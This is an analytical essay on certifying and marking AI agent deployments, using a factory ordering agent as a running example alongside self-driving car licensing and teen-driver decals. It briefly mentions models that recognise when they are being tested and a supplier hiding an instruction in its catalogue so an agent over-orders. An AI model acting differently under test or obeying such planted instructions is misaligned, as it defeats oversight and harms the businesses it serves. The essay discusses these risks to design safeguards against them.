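*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) is the most detailed proposal for certifying whole deployments. The first author, Mike Hsu, used to head the US agency that supervises national banks, and several contributors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks. Hsu and colleagues wrote the proposal for banks and insurers, but they think its structure could work elsewhere if experts in each field filled in the details.

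They define reliability as assurance that an agent stays within its intended bounds. A profile therefore starts by stating the bounds. For a deployment D, the scope is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

The table shows what each part means and how the pump manufacturer might fill it in.

| Part | Meaning | The ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| T | Autonomy tier, from T0 (reads and suggests only) to T4 (acts without approval and stops itself safely) | T3: completes orders alone, but asks a person when unsure or above €2,000 |
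| O | Operational design domain, the setting in which the agent should work | Standard bearings and seals from six approved suppliers |
| A⁺ | Kinds of action it may take | Read stock records, email suppliers, place orders that can still be cancelled |
| A⁻ | Kinds of action it may not take | Release payments, change its own permissions, create other agents |
| C | Control envelope, the safeguards around it | Payment limit at the bank, a log of every action, a tested off switch |

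The owner then claims only that the agent works reliably within this scope. An assessor can test every part of that claim. It is false if the agent's password lets it release payments, if the agent orders electric motors when someone asks for them, or if the manual describes an off switch that doesn't exist.

The full profile adds the evidence, the minimum requirements (which Hsu and colleagues call *floors*), the validity period, and the issuer. An agent has to meet every floor, and a good average can't make up for missing one. In their example of an agent that reviews suspicious bank transactions, one floor is that it never invents a fact in a report. For the ordering agent, a floor might be that it never attempts a prohibited action during the tests.

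A deployment whose bounds or fallback nobody has specified gets the status U, for "unprofiled". Hsu and colleagues want its owner to supply what is missing, suspend the agent, or formally accept a high risk. Unprofiled status differs from provisional status, because a new agent can have a complete profile on its first day. An agent that has been placing orders for three years can still be unprofiled if nobody ever wrote down what it may do.

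#### When a human approves everything

Autonomy tier T2 means that a person approves every material action. Many owners would like to claim it because human checks are reassuring. Hsu and colleagues want to see the approval log and don't accept the software's settings as proof. The deployment is T2 if the reviewer takes time over orders, changes some and rejects others. If the reviewer approves whatever appears, it counts as T3.

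If the factory's buyer approves 60 orders in four minutes every morning, the agent is in practice ordering alone. The log might mislead, though, because even a careful reviewer would reject few orders from a very good agent. Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest inserting a few wrong orders and blocking them before they reach a supplier. If the buyer approves an order for 4,000 bearings when the factory needs 400, the approval step provides little protection.

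This is one of the most useful ideas in the draft, because without it the clerk could relax for a bad reason. It is also awkward to carry out, because nobody has settled how fast is too fast and the test measures an employee as well as an agent. Hsu and colleagues call for safeguards to stop employers from using the results to punish reviewers.

#### Who did the testing

The draft has three levels of assurance:

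- Level 1, asserted: the owner compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent.
- Level 2, validated: the owner tests the agent in its own environment.
- Level 3, verified: a qualified independent assessor runs the same kind of tests.

Each of the four axes (autonomy, domain, actions and controls) gets its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. For example, an outside firm might verify the ordering agent's permissions and payment limit, while the manufacturer tests the agent's behaviour with the six suppliers and only a policy document supports the claim about human oversight. The levels would then be 3, 3, 2 and 1, so the headline level would be 1. This rule stops an owner from paying for independent tests of the easy parts and advertising the result as if it covered everything.

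An agent can separately earn a "benchmarked" flag, which means an independent assessor ran it in a shared test environment with hidden tasks. Only these results support comparisons between companies. A test in the manufacturer's own environment is more realistic, but another factory's agent will have faced different orders. The flag doesn't raise the headline level because a standard environment may differ a lot from the factory.

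#### Why there is no overall grade

Hsu and colleagues refuse to combine a profile's results into one score, and their refusal is a serious objection to a simple public badge. Suppose one agent often gets delivery dates slightly wrong, and another is almost perfect but once tried to order a thousand times the quantity needed. An average could give them the same grade, even though the clerk should check dates on the first agent's orders and quantities on the second's.

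The headline level doesn't solve this problem, because it measures the evidence about an agent rather than how reliable the agent is. An agent that makes mistakes in 3% of orders and one that makes them in 0.1% could both be at Level 3, if both meet the floors. A clerk who saw "Level 3" on an email would probably read it as "very reliable".

In *SwarmScore V2 Canary*, Stone (2026) takes the opposite approach, scoring agents in an online marketplace out of 1,000. Agents can earn up to 300 points each for executing tasks and honouring payments, 150 each for handling long tasks and proving identity, and 100 for safety, measured by whether they refuse harmful requests in tests. An agent could score 900 with no points for safety, so this scheme also relies on a floor, a separate safety minimum that keeps such an agent out of the top tier.

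The draft's own example also shows how easily a compound score can be miscalculated. An agent earns 9 points on 12 safety tests with different weights. The draft divides the points by the number of tests and gets a safety score of 75, but under its formula the divisor should be the sum of the weights, 10.1, which gives 89. The top tier requires at least 80, so the error would keep the agent out of that tier, and a buyer who saw only the final score couldn't detect it.

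A short badge could state what it covers instead of giving an average grade. For example, "Standard bearings, up to €2,000, independently tested, valid until 31 March" fits on one line of an email. The clerk could see at once that this doesn't cover an order for electric motors. The details could be stored in a credential that her company's software checks.

#### What the profile can't do yet

Hsu and colleagues list eight limitations:

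- A profile describes one moment, while agents keep changing.
- Tests leave out some of the complexity of real use.
- The two lower levels rely on owners assessing themselves.
- Owners and vendors have an incentive to choose flattering classifications.
- The signs of careless human approval still need calibration in practice.
- The lists of domains, actions and controls will need constant maintenance.
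- A profile doesn't cover fairness, privacy, legal compliance or cybersecurity.
- If many agents run on one platform, a fault in the platform's profile undermines all of theirs.

The self-assessment problem matters most for a public mark, because Level 1 is by far the cheapest and is where most small companies would start. The clerk would then rely on documents written by the company that wants her to accept its order. Level 3 depends on independent assessors, and the draft leaves open who would qualify and how to keep them independent. Another problem with the tests is that some models can recognise when someone is testing them.

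The proposal also needs testing. Hsu and colleagues set out five phases, the first of which checks whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. If one assessor calls the ordering agent T3 and another calls it T4, the rest of the profile won't be of much use. They also say it is an open question which parts of a profile best predict real incidents. Until someone answers it, nobody can say whether a clerk is right to trust a Level 3 agent more than a Level 1 agent.

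### Expiry and demotion

In the two worked examples that Hsu and colleagues give, a profile lasts one month. It ends sooner if something important changes. The changes that normally void a profile include:

- a move into a new domain, such as from bearings to electric motors
- a new kind of action with greater consequences, such as paying invoices
- the removal of a critical safeguard, such as the bank's €2,000 limit
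- new access or a new owner
- new ways for the agent to delegate work to other agents
- a change of model or surrounding software that could alter the behaviour the tests measured

Smaller changes may need only a partial retest. If the manufacturer adds a seventh bearing supplier with the same kind of catalogue, repeating every test of the off switch seems wasteful. Hsu and colleagues want each profile to carry a machine-readable list of such changes, so that a new model version suspends the profile the same day. They leave open exactly which changes should require a full retest, and that decision will determine much of the cost.

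In Stone's draft, by contrast, a major model update makes only the agent's safety score provisional, for 30 days. This seems too narrow for ordering, because a new model can just as easily get worse at reading part numbers as at refusing harmful requests. Stone assumes that scores stay stable after an update, but wants this tested, and calls for a review of the design if more than 20% of agents' scores change by more than 15 points. The draft is a single author's work in progress. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, hosts it, but that doesn't imply endorsement.

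An agent's tier should also depend on its mistakes in real use, but demotion after any single mistake works badly. At 40 orders a week, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% would make at least one mistake in more than half of all months, so a good agent would keep losing its tier. If demotion took four mistakes in a month, the good agent would lose its tier in about one month in a hundred, while an agent whose failure rate had risen to 3% would lose it in about three months out of four.

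That rule suits ordinary mistakes. But if an order is a thousand times too large, the manufacturer should stop the agent at once and investigate, however good its record. Both rules work only if the clerk has somewhere to report mistakes.

Owners will want some protection against unfair demotion. Stone gives an agent's operator seven days to appeal against a test result, and gives agents with a safety score below 60 a 30-day period to improve before the marketplace makes them less visible. That is fair to the operator, but during those 30 days buyers would still see a badly performing agent listed as before. A better rule would impose the restrictions immediately and let the owner appeal while they apply. The clerk could still accept orders from the agent if a person at the factory approved each one.

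### Licences in stages

California already licenses self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has one permit for testing with a safety driver, one for testing without a driver, and one for deployment to the public. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Waymo got its permit for driverless testing in October 2018 and permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, at any hour, in August 2023.

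These stages are mostly steps in autonomy. Companies must support each application with safety evidence. A pedestrian can learn from the permit that regulators considered this evidence good enough for the car to drive without a person at the wheel, but not how often the car makes mistakes. A tier for ordering agents could work the same way, allowing orders up to €2,000 at first and €20,000 later, with a maximum failure rate for each step.

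California has also shown how demotion works. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit for testing with safety drivers, so it went back to an earlier stage. The suspension applied to Cruise's entire driverless fleet in the state, which makes sense for cars that share software. It would make sense to demote all copies of an ordering agent together for the same reason.

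In January 2026, Utah announced a staged pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could renew that class on its own. The pilot excluded some riskier drugs, including addictive painkillers.

The Utah rule counts each class of medicine separately, so a good record with blood-pressure tablets doesn't qualify the system for antidepressants. The manufacturer could do the same for bearings, seals and motors. But 250 reviews are too few to rule out rare harms. If doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1.2%. A system that went on to renew 100,000 prescriptions could still make more than a thousand serious errors. Doctors can catch a clearly bad system in the first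 250 reviews, but finding rare errors takes continued checks after promotion.

### An agent that changes every month

If the agent's developer releases a major update every month, and each update makes the tier provisional for 30 days, the agent will almost never leave provisional status. It will also stay provisional if the tier depends on real orders and every update resets the count. At 40 orders a week, the factory collects only about 170 orders between updates. Even a month without failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.8%, so the agent could never earn a 1% tier.

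If nearly every agent is always marked "provisional," the clerk can't use the mark to decide which orders to check. Gmail's long-lived beta label had the same problem.

Simulated tests could let an agent change versions without a gap in its tier. The manufacturer could keep the old version in service, with its tier, while it runs the new one through 300 varied test orders overnight, and switch only if the new version passes. This works as long as the developer still offers the old version and doesn't change it without notice. But even an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% would fail a monthly 300-order test about three times a year by chance, and the manufacturer would then have to keep using the old version for longer.

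Some evidence from real use could also carry over to the new version. The manufacturer could replay its last 2,000 orders with both versions. If they propose the same order in 1,970 cases, the buyer only needs to examine the other 30. Replays can't show how a supplier would have responded to a differently worded email, so the new version would still need fresh negotiation tests, but this would be much less work than repeating all the tests.

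Waymo's permits suggest another approach. The company changed its software many times between 2018 and 2023 without returning to the first stage after every release, though it needs the DMV's approval before it deploys its cars in new areas. In effect, the regulator relies on Waymo to test its own updates and steps in when the limits on its operation change or something goes wrong. That may be reasonable for a company with a large testing operation and a regulator watching it. The pump manufacturer has neither, so it would have to rely on its agent's developer to test each update, and on its own tests for the settings it chose.

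Safeguards outside the agent, such as the bank's payment limit, can keep their status even when the model loses its own. Hsu and colleagues propose a separate profile for platforms on which a company's staff build many agents. This profile covers only what the platform prevents those agents from doing. The clerk could therefore have long-lasting assurance about the limit, alongside a claim about correct orders that the manufacturer renews every month.

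An agent updated monthly could therefore leave provisional status for a modest tier, such as a failure rate below 1% on standard parts. A 0.1% tier is much harder because it would take about 3,000 varied test orders for every update, and at that failure rate the differences between the simulated supplier and real ones could easily matter more than the agent's remaining mistakes. To support that tier with real orders alone, the manufacturer would have to leave the agent unchanged for almost a year and a half.

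## How a mark reaches people and other machines

Suppose the ordering agent has earned a tier for standard bearings, and its emails end with "independently tested, valid until 31 March". The clerk at the bearing distributor has little reason to believe that line, since anyone can type it. But her company's software can check a digital signature and show her the result.

### From the assessor to the distributor's computer

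Most designs use a *verifiable credential*, a digital statement that reveals any tampering. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes how an issuer, such as a regulator or a model auditor, signs claims about an agent, which the agent keeps in a digital wallet. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) presents a working prototype in which agents swap credentials issued by third parties at the start of a conversation.

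The ordering agent's assessor would put the tier, its scope, the tested version and the expiry date into a credential and sign it with a secret key. The distributor's software would check the signature with the assessor's public key. If someone at the factory had changed €2,000 to €20,000 in the credential, the check would fail. The software would need to make several other checks too.

| Check | What it catches | What can still go wrong |
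|---|---|---|
| Signature | An edited or invented credential | The assessor tested badly, or a thief has its key |
| Issuer on an approved list | A credential from an unknown assessor | Nobody agrees on who belongs on the list |
| Proof that the agent holds its own secret key | A credential copied from another agent | Someone copied the key as well |
| Expiry date | An old credential | The agent became unreliable before the date |
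| Revocation | A credential that the assessor has withdrawn | The software's information is out of date |
| Match with the tested deployment | A changed model, tool or instruction | The match leaves out something that matters |

The issuer's checks matter most, because a signature protects a false claim just as well as a true one. In *AgentDID* (2026), the issuer verifies which language model the agent runs on and whether it can reach the tools it declares. These checks would catch an owner who claims to use a better model than they do, but they don't test whether the orders are right.

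Revocation has to be fast because software can repeat a mistake quickly. If a thousand factories use the same agent and each places 40 orders a week, the agent places about 8,000 orders every working day. A distributor network that updated its list of revoked credentials once a day could accept thousands of orders after the assessor withdrew the tier, compared with about 80 if it updated the list every five minutes.

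Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, recommends even fresher information for purchases. AGTP is a proposed protocol for communication between agents. When an agent buys something, Hood wants software to ignore any behaviour score calculated more than 30 seconds earlier. However, the evidence behind the score can be much older. A score calculated 20 seconds ago could still reflect orders that a different model placed last year.

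The distributor also needs a rule for when it can't reach the revocation service. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for identifying agents in which software can fall back to weaker checks if the public log is unavailable, and records that it did so. That may be acceptable for identity, but for a reliability tier it would be safer to treat the agent as provisional until the service is back.

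### A tested agent's credential on a changed agent

Courtney and colleagues also describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. The supplier's certificate stays valid even though it no longer runs the audited software. If the pump manufacturer did this, its credential would pass every check in the table except the last.

The match usually relies on a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent's certificate names its model provider, model and version, and includes a hash covering its tools. If the tools change, the hash no longer matches and the agent loses access.

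This design has two gaps. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only a public description, so a vendor could rewrite the tool without changing the hash. The hash also leaves out the agent's memory. If the agent had wrongly stored in memory that the factory counts bearings in boxes of ten, it would order ten times too many and still match its certificate.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) adds a hash of the system prompt, the standing instructions that an owner gives a model. In its simulation, the software refused a request if the running model, a tool or the prompt differed from the approved version. But the check ran in the same program as the rest of the simulation, and only when a request first entered the system. In real use, a manufacturer could run such a check on its own agent and report the result, and the distributor would have to trust the report.

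*Remote attestation* reduces the need for trust by having a security chip measure the software and sign the measurement. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) simulated a version in which the signed report also covers a hash of the agent's output and a fresh random number. An attacker could not swap in a different output and keep a valid report. The experiment used a stand-in for the model, so it tested only the signing method. Even a real report would only link an order to a particular set-up, and a tested set-up can still produce a wrong order.

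*Agent Authenticator* (2026) applies the idea earlier. In its cloud version, a separate service releases the agent's keys only if the environment matches an expected measurement, and each credential lasts for one task. A changed agent would then have no key to sign with, as long as the measurement covered the change.

The pump manufacturer would find the model itself difficult to verify. A small company would probably rent it from a developer over the internet, so a chip in the factory could not measure it. The developer would have to attest that it was still serving the tested version, because otherwise the version number in the credential would rest only on the developer's promise.

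The cheaper alternative is to make owners report changes. Much like Hsu and colleagues, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats a new prompt, model or tool as a reason for revocation or fresh approval. Reporting is easy to set up but works only if owners are honest and organised, so an assessor should also carry out surprise inspections.

An unchanged agent can go wrong too. The survey *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that none of the credential systems it covers can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or "adversarially manipulated". For example, a supplier could hide an instruction in its catalogue that makes the agent order more, and every hash would still match.

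### What exists in late 2026

Most current projects help a counterpart find out who owns the agent it is dealing with. The most developed open project is probably ANS, which links each agent to a domain name. A registrar confirms that the owner controls the domain, issues certificates, and records each registration in a log that nobody can secretly edit.

The draft version by Courtney and colleagues, which the IETF lists as an individual submission, expired in October 2026. In November the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took on ANS, with seven specification documents and eleven supporting organisations. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* still describes the published specifications as drafts. There are already products, however. In *Discover Verified*, a registry run by GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names, an agent's public page shows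 its owner, version, certificates and other technical details, but test results are not listed.

ANS has bronze, silver and gold levels, which describe how many identity checks the software of the party dealing with an agent ran. Two distributors could deal with the same agent on the same day, and one could reach bronze while the other reached gold. A clerk could easily mistake these levels for reliability tiers.

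ANS also proves less about whether an agent has changed than some of its supporters suggest. According to Courtney and colleagues, it proves which version the owner *declared*, and they list checks on the running software as future work. But Sine (2026) writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that ANS lets a business verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to ANS.

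Courtney and colleagues expect rating services to build up an agent's reputation under its domain name, across versions. That makes sense for judging whether the manufacturer pays its bills, but a new model that misreads part numbers would start with the old model's good record.

ANS could still carry a reliability tier. An agent can publish an optional "Trust Card" with claims from outside auditors, which could include the assessor's credential. Someone would first have to define a standard format for the claim and decide which assessors to accept. Both tasks are listed as future work.

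Hood's draft comes closer to grading reliability, but its three "trust tiers" show only how well someone verified the agent's identity. Hood bars agents in the lowest tier, "Experimental", from real use. The clerk should therefore never meet one, whereas an experimental aircraft can legally fly over her house.

Hood puts behaviour in a separate score from 0 to 1. New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60, so a score of 0.5 could belong to an agent with no record or to one with a mixed record. Each scoring company chooses its own formula, as credit bureaus do, so a 0.78 may mean different things at different companies. The clerk also couldn't convert either number into a failure rate for bearing orders.

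The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, has the broadest plans. ITU (2026) announced a focus group that will work on identity and trustworthiness, including benchmarks for continuously assessing agents. The group scheduled its first meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 in Paris. Its reports will not be formal ITU standards, though they could become the basis for some.

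"Know Your Agent" is a looser idea, named after banks' "know your customer" checks. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) proposes that services check who runs an agent and what its principal allowed, then apply their own limits. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who leads the industry group FIDO Alliance, likewise asks for verified identity, defined authority and a way to withdraw it, but neither proposal grades reliability.

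| Project | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | Identity, with room for outside auditors' claims | Draft specifications, with some products |
| DNSid, another domain-based scheme, which Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, describes | Identity | A design submitted to the internet's main standards body |
| AGTP trust tiers | Identity in the tiers, behaviour in a separate score | Individual draft, due to expire on 30 December |
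| Know Your Agent | Identity and authority | Proposals |
| ITU focus group | Identity and reliability, if it follows its plans | Early work, no standard |

### Signs that people see

Once the distributor's software has checked a credential, it has to show the clerk the result. A badge should appear beside the sender's name, in a part of the screen that the email can't alter. On the phone, the agent could say, "I'm an automated buyer and I'm new, so please read the order back to me." The clerk would then know what to do, but she can't check the credential's signature by listening, so her screen would have to confirm it.

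Web browsers have already tried a similar badge. From about 2007, a company could buy an *extended-validation certificate*, which required the issuer to verify the company's legal identity. Browsers displayed the company's name, usually in green, next to the web address. This was meant to help people spot fake sites.

Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, asked 27 people to tell real websites from fakes. People without training didn't notice the extended validation indicator and did no better than a group that never saw it. People who had read a help file were more likely to accept both real and fake sites as real. The study was small, but the second result is a reason to worry that training won't solve the problem.

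People are also bad at noticing that a sign is missing. For *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked bank customers to log in after removing the browser's signs of a secure connection, and they all still entered their passwords. The researchers then removed a picture that customers had chosen to recognise their bank's real site, and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still logged in. A scheme that marks only validated agents would need the clerk to notice when the mark is missing.

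*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test, in which Google hid the company name from some Chrome users during ordinary browsing. Most measures of their behaviour didn't change. In separate surveys, none of 14 variations of the company name and web address significantly improved people's understanding of which site they were on. Later that year, Chrome and Firefox moved the name into a panel that users had to click to open.

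Something similar happened with the browser padlock. Shikiar credits it with giving people a reason to trust unfamiliar shops, but offers no evidence. When Google announced in 2023 that it would replace Chrome's padlock, it reported that only 11% of people in its research understood what the symbol meant. The padlock shows that the connection is secure, and a fraudulent shop can have a secure connection. Both accounts could be right, since a misunderstood symbol can still reassure people. A reliability badge that reassured people who misunderstood it would do harm.

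The clerk may do better than web users. She handles fewer orders than they visit pages, her employer can train her, and she may lose an afternoon if she makes a mistake. Still, people learn to ignore signs like a small badge on every email.

Warnings that interrupt people work better. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent participants fake phishing emails and compared browser warnings. Of the people who saw a warning that blocked the page, 79% heeded it, while only one person heeded a warning that didn't interrupt. Too many interruptions can cause the same problem as the badge, though. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about faulty security certificates.

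The distributor's system should therefore interrupt the clerk only when the tier matters to the order. If a tier covers standard bearings up to €2,000 and the agent orders €9,000 worth of motors, the system could hold the order until the clerk has phoned the factory, so the check wouldn't depend on her noticing a badge.

#### Turquoise lamps

Some self-driving cars have a comparable sign for people outside the car, turquoise lamps that light up while the automated system is driving. Engineers chose the colour because few other vehicle lights or traffic signals use it.

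In 2023, Mercedes-Benz received permission to use the lamps on test cars in California and on production cars in Nevada. German authorities later allowed the company to test them in Germany. These permissions don't oblige any other company to fit the lamps. In China, several carmakers have fitted turquoise lamps that also come on for driver assistance, when a human still has to pay attention. Japan's transport ministry asked makers of highly automated cars to put a sticker on the back, which stays on even when a person is driving.

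A turquoise lamp shows that an AI is driving, and perhaps roughly how autonomous it is, but not how reliable it is. Differences between countries could also lead a pedestrian who learned the colour's meaning in Nevada to misread it in Shanghai.

### Agents that carry no mark

An agent can also avoid the system by working through its principal's browser. The factory's buyer logs in to the distributor's web shop, and the agent clicks the buttons. Loosemore points out that the shop may then receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the buyer. Software that looks for robotic behaviour will catch some of these agents, but it can't reliably determine what the buyer allowed them to do.

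This limits every design for a status mark. Even if the law required all agents to carry one, an order without a mark could come from a person or from an undeclared agent. The distributor would need to stay cautious in either case, and it would have trouble enforcing the law against agents it can't detect.

Loosemore proposes limiting the action, whoever performs it. A shop can cap the size of an order, ask the customer to confirm anything unusual, send a receipt and allow time to cancel. If the factory normally buys 400 bearings, an order for 4,000 should require confirmation whether a person, a new agent or a well-tested one placed it. The confirmation request should go to the buyer's phone, because an agent that controls the browser could click "yes" on a request shown in the browser.

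With such limits in place, a mark is still useful for granting exceptions, such as letting a well-tested agent skip the extra confirmation on routine orders. Such exceptions would also give owners a reason to declare their agents.

### Public, on request, or only for some readers

A public mark reaches a clerk who has never heard of reliability tiers and so wouldn't ask about them. It also reaches competitors and people looking for a weak agent to exploit. A manufacturer, for example, may not want every supplier to know that its purchasing system is three weeks old.

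A mark shown only on request works much better for software than for people. The distributor's system can automatically request a credential from every agent, but a person has to think of asking, and the browser studies suggest that few would. When browsers moved company names behind a click, they in effect turned a public mark into one shown only on request.

A verifiable credential consists of separate claims that software can check individually, so an agent could show that its tier covers this order without revealing its failure rate or its other customers. But if the distributor checks with the assessor for revocation before every order, the assessor can learn who trades with whom. Courtney and colleagues allow an agent to attach a receipt that software can check without contacting the log, but the receipt won't show a revocation made after it was issued.

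A third option is to show the mark only to regulated parties, such as the factory's bank. The bank could refuse large payments from a provisional agent without telling the distributor why. Courtney and colleagues describe private versions of ANS, for one company or a group of partners, that could support this restricted access. The payment limit would protect the clerk, but she wouldn't know to check the part numbers, and a bank can't see that the factory needed a different seal.

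For ordering agents, the best arrangement is probably a mark that any counterpart's software can request, with a visible warning when an order falls outside the tier. A private customer who gets a call from a company's agent has no such software, so the agent would have to announce its provisional status at the start of the call.

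## Whether people take more care around a marked beginner

A customer who hears "I'm new, so please read the order back to me" might do so, or might get impatient and hurry through the call. Most of the evidence on how people treat marked beginners comes from driving. A fact sheet from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) lists three ways a sticker on a young driver's car could prevent crashes: other drivers could take more care, the young driver could behave better, and the police could enforce restrictions more easily. Similarly, a badge on an ordering agent could make a clerk check its orders more carefully, push the agent's owner to fix its mistakes, or let a bank block payments above the agent's limit.

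### A cyclist in a "novice" vest

In *The influence of a bicycle commuter's appearance on drivers' overtaking proximities*, Walker, Garrard and Jowitt (2013) tested whether drivers leave more room for a beginner. Garrard cycled his usual 26-kilometre commute west of London for several months and drew a card each day to decide which of seven outfits to wear. A sensor on the bicycle measured how close each vehicle came, and 5,690 overtakes met the study's conditions, such as daylight and no rain.

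One outfit included a yellow vest with the words "Novice Cyclist, Pass Slowly". On average, drivers gave a rider wearing it no more room than one in a racing cyclist's skin-tight kit. Only the outfit with a vest reading "POLICEwitness.com – Move Over – Camera Cyclist" significantly changed the average distance.

| Outfit | Overtakes closer than 1 metre | Overtakes closer than 50 cm |
|---|---|---|
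| Police and camera vest | 24.5% | 0.5% |
| High-visibility jacket | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| "Novice Cyclist" vest | 31.7% | 1.6% |
| Casual clothes | 33.0% | 1.2% |
| Racing kit | 37.1% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary cycling clothes | 39.2% | 1.8% |
| "POLITE notice" vest | 43.1% | 2.1% |

Drivers made fewer close passes when the rider wore the novice vest than when the rider wore ordinary cycling clothes. But they made slightly fewer still when the rider wore a bright jacket with no words, so the word "novice" probably added nothing. The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

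Drivers probably understood the vest. Walker and colleagues showed drawings of the outfits to 269 people, who rated the novice's experience at 2.1 out of 7 and the racer's at 5.8, and thought the novice was much more likely to wobble. Drivers also seem to have read the vests on the road, because they treated "POLICE" and "POLITE" very differently.

The police vest may have worked because it suggested that careless drivers could get into trouble. The experiment can't show whether the word "police" or the mention of a camera mattered more, and it used only one rider on one route. Walker and colleagues expect that any outfit that worked would become less effective if many cyclists wore it.

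The clerk at the bearing distributor has more reason to care than those drivers did, because a wrong order may take her an afternoon to sort out, while a driver who passes a novice too closely usually suffers nothing. Still, the result suggests that telling people "this agent is new" has little effect by itself. Her employer could give her another reason to act on it by requiring her to confirm large orders from provisional agents and recording whether she did.

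### New Jersey's red stickers

In May 2010 New Jersey became the first US state to require young beginners to mark their cars. Drivers under 21 with a learner's permit or an intermediate licence must put small red reflective decals on their number plates, or risk a $100 fine. The rule, known as Kyleigh's Law, is named after Kyleigh D'Alessio, a 16-year-old who died in 2006 in a car driven by another teenager.

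The early results looked good. According to *Graduated driver licensing decal law* (2013), police issued 14% more citations for breaking the licence restrictions in the first year, and the crash rate of young drivers on intermediate licences fell by 9%. Allison Curry and other researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia then looked at two years of data in *Long-term changes in crash rates* and reported that the crash rate was 9.5% lower than in the four years before the law. They estimated that the law had spared 3,197 young drivers a crash.

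#### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The law applied to all these drivers from the same day, so there was no similar group without decals. The researchers adjusted for the season, petrol prices and the crash rate of drivers aged 21 to 24, who didn't need decals. This should remove the effect of anything that changed driving for both age groups, such as a recession, but not of anything that changed only for teenagers in 2010. For example, the public argument about the law may have led parents to talk to their children about driving.

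Crash rates were already falling by 1.8% a year before the law. The midpoints of the two periods are a little over three years apart, so the old trend alone would have lowered the rate by 5% to 6%, more than half of the 9.5% drop. However, rates fell faster after the law, by 7.9% a year, and the first-year study still found a 9% drop after adjusting for the overall trend. The law probably prevented crashes, but the figure of 3,197 drivers is much less certain than it looks.

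The low uptake is another reason for caution. Insurance Journal's *Few New Jersey Teens Are Complying with New Driver-Decal Law, State Says* reported in the law's first month that the state had sold 59,537 pairs of decals, while at least 250,000 drivers had to display them. If the share of drivers with decals had stayed below a quarter and only those drivers had become safer, their crash rate would have had to fall by about 40% to produce the overall drop, which seems too large an effect for a sticker. Either many more drivers bought decals later, or something besides the decals made young drivers safer.

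#### Why crashes may have fallen

New Jersey introduced the decals mainly to help police enforce the limits on night driving and passengers. *Young Driver Compliance With Graduated Driver Licensing Restrictions* tested whether young drivers obeyed those limits more often afterwards. The researchers looked at 20,593 young drivers in crashes that were not their fault. They are roughly a random sample of the young drivers on the road, so the share of them breaking a limit is a fair estimate for the whole group.

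Compliance hardly changed. The share of young drivers on the road at prohibited hours was 1.75% before the law and 1.71% after, and the share carrying too many passengers was 8.68% before and 8.31% after. Neither difference was statistically significant. Most young drivers were already obeying the limits, so the police had little to improve. The increase in citations also seems to have come mostly in the first few months, according to CHOP's *New Jersey's Graduated Driver Decals Linked to Fewer Crashes*.

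More care by other drivers doesn't explain the whole drop either, because single-vehicle crashes also fell, and how carefully other people drive usually makes no difference to those. After the law, single-vehicle crashes fell by 13% a year among 18-year-olds and by nearly 17% a year among 19-year-olds, though they had not fallen significantly in the four years before.

The remaining explanation is that the young drivers themselves drove better. Aimee Palumbo, who led the compliance study, suggests in CHOP's *Measuring the Effect of the NJ Decal Provision on GDL Compliance* that teenagers with a decal may have used their phones less, worn seat belts more or generally driven more carefully. She mentions an Australian study in which a substantial proportion of young drivers seemed to do so. This is plausible because teenagers with a red decal know that police officers and neighbours can pick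 them out, but the crash records can't confirm it.

The same decals made no detectable difference for learners. *Association between New Jersey's Graduated Driver Licensing decal provision and crash rates* found that learners' crash rate fell at about the same pace before and after the law. In CHOP's *Evaluating the Effect of GDL Decals on Drivers with Learner Permits*, the researchers attribute this to learners having an adult beside them and already crashing very rarely. By the same logic, an agent's badge would add little while the factory's buyer carefully checks every order, and more once the agent orders alone.

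#### The fear of predators

Many parents worried that the decals would show strangers which cars had teenagers in them. In response, New Jersey asked about 600 police agencies whether anyone had reported a crime against a young driver because of a decal. The state's Division of Criminal Justice published the first results in an interim report, *Kyleigh's Law* (2011).

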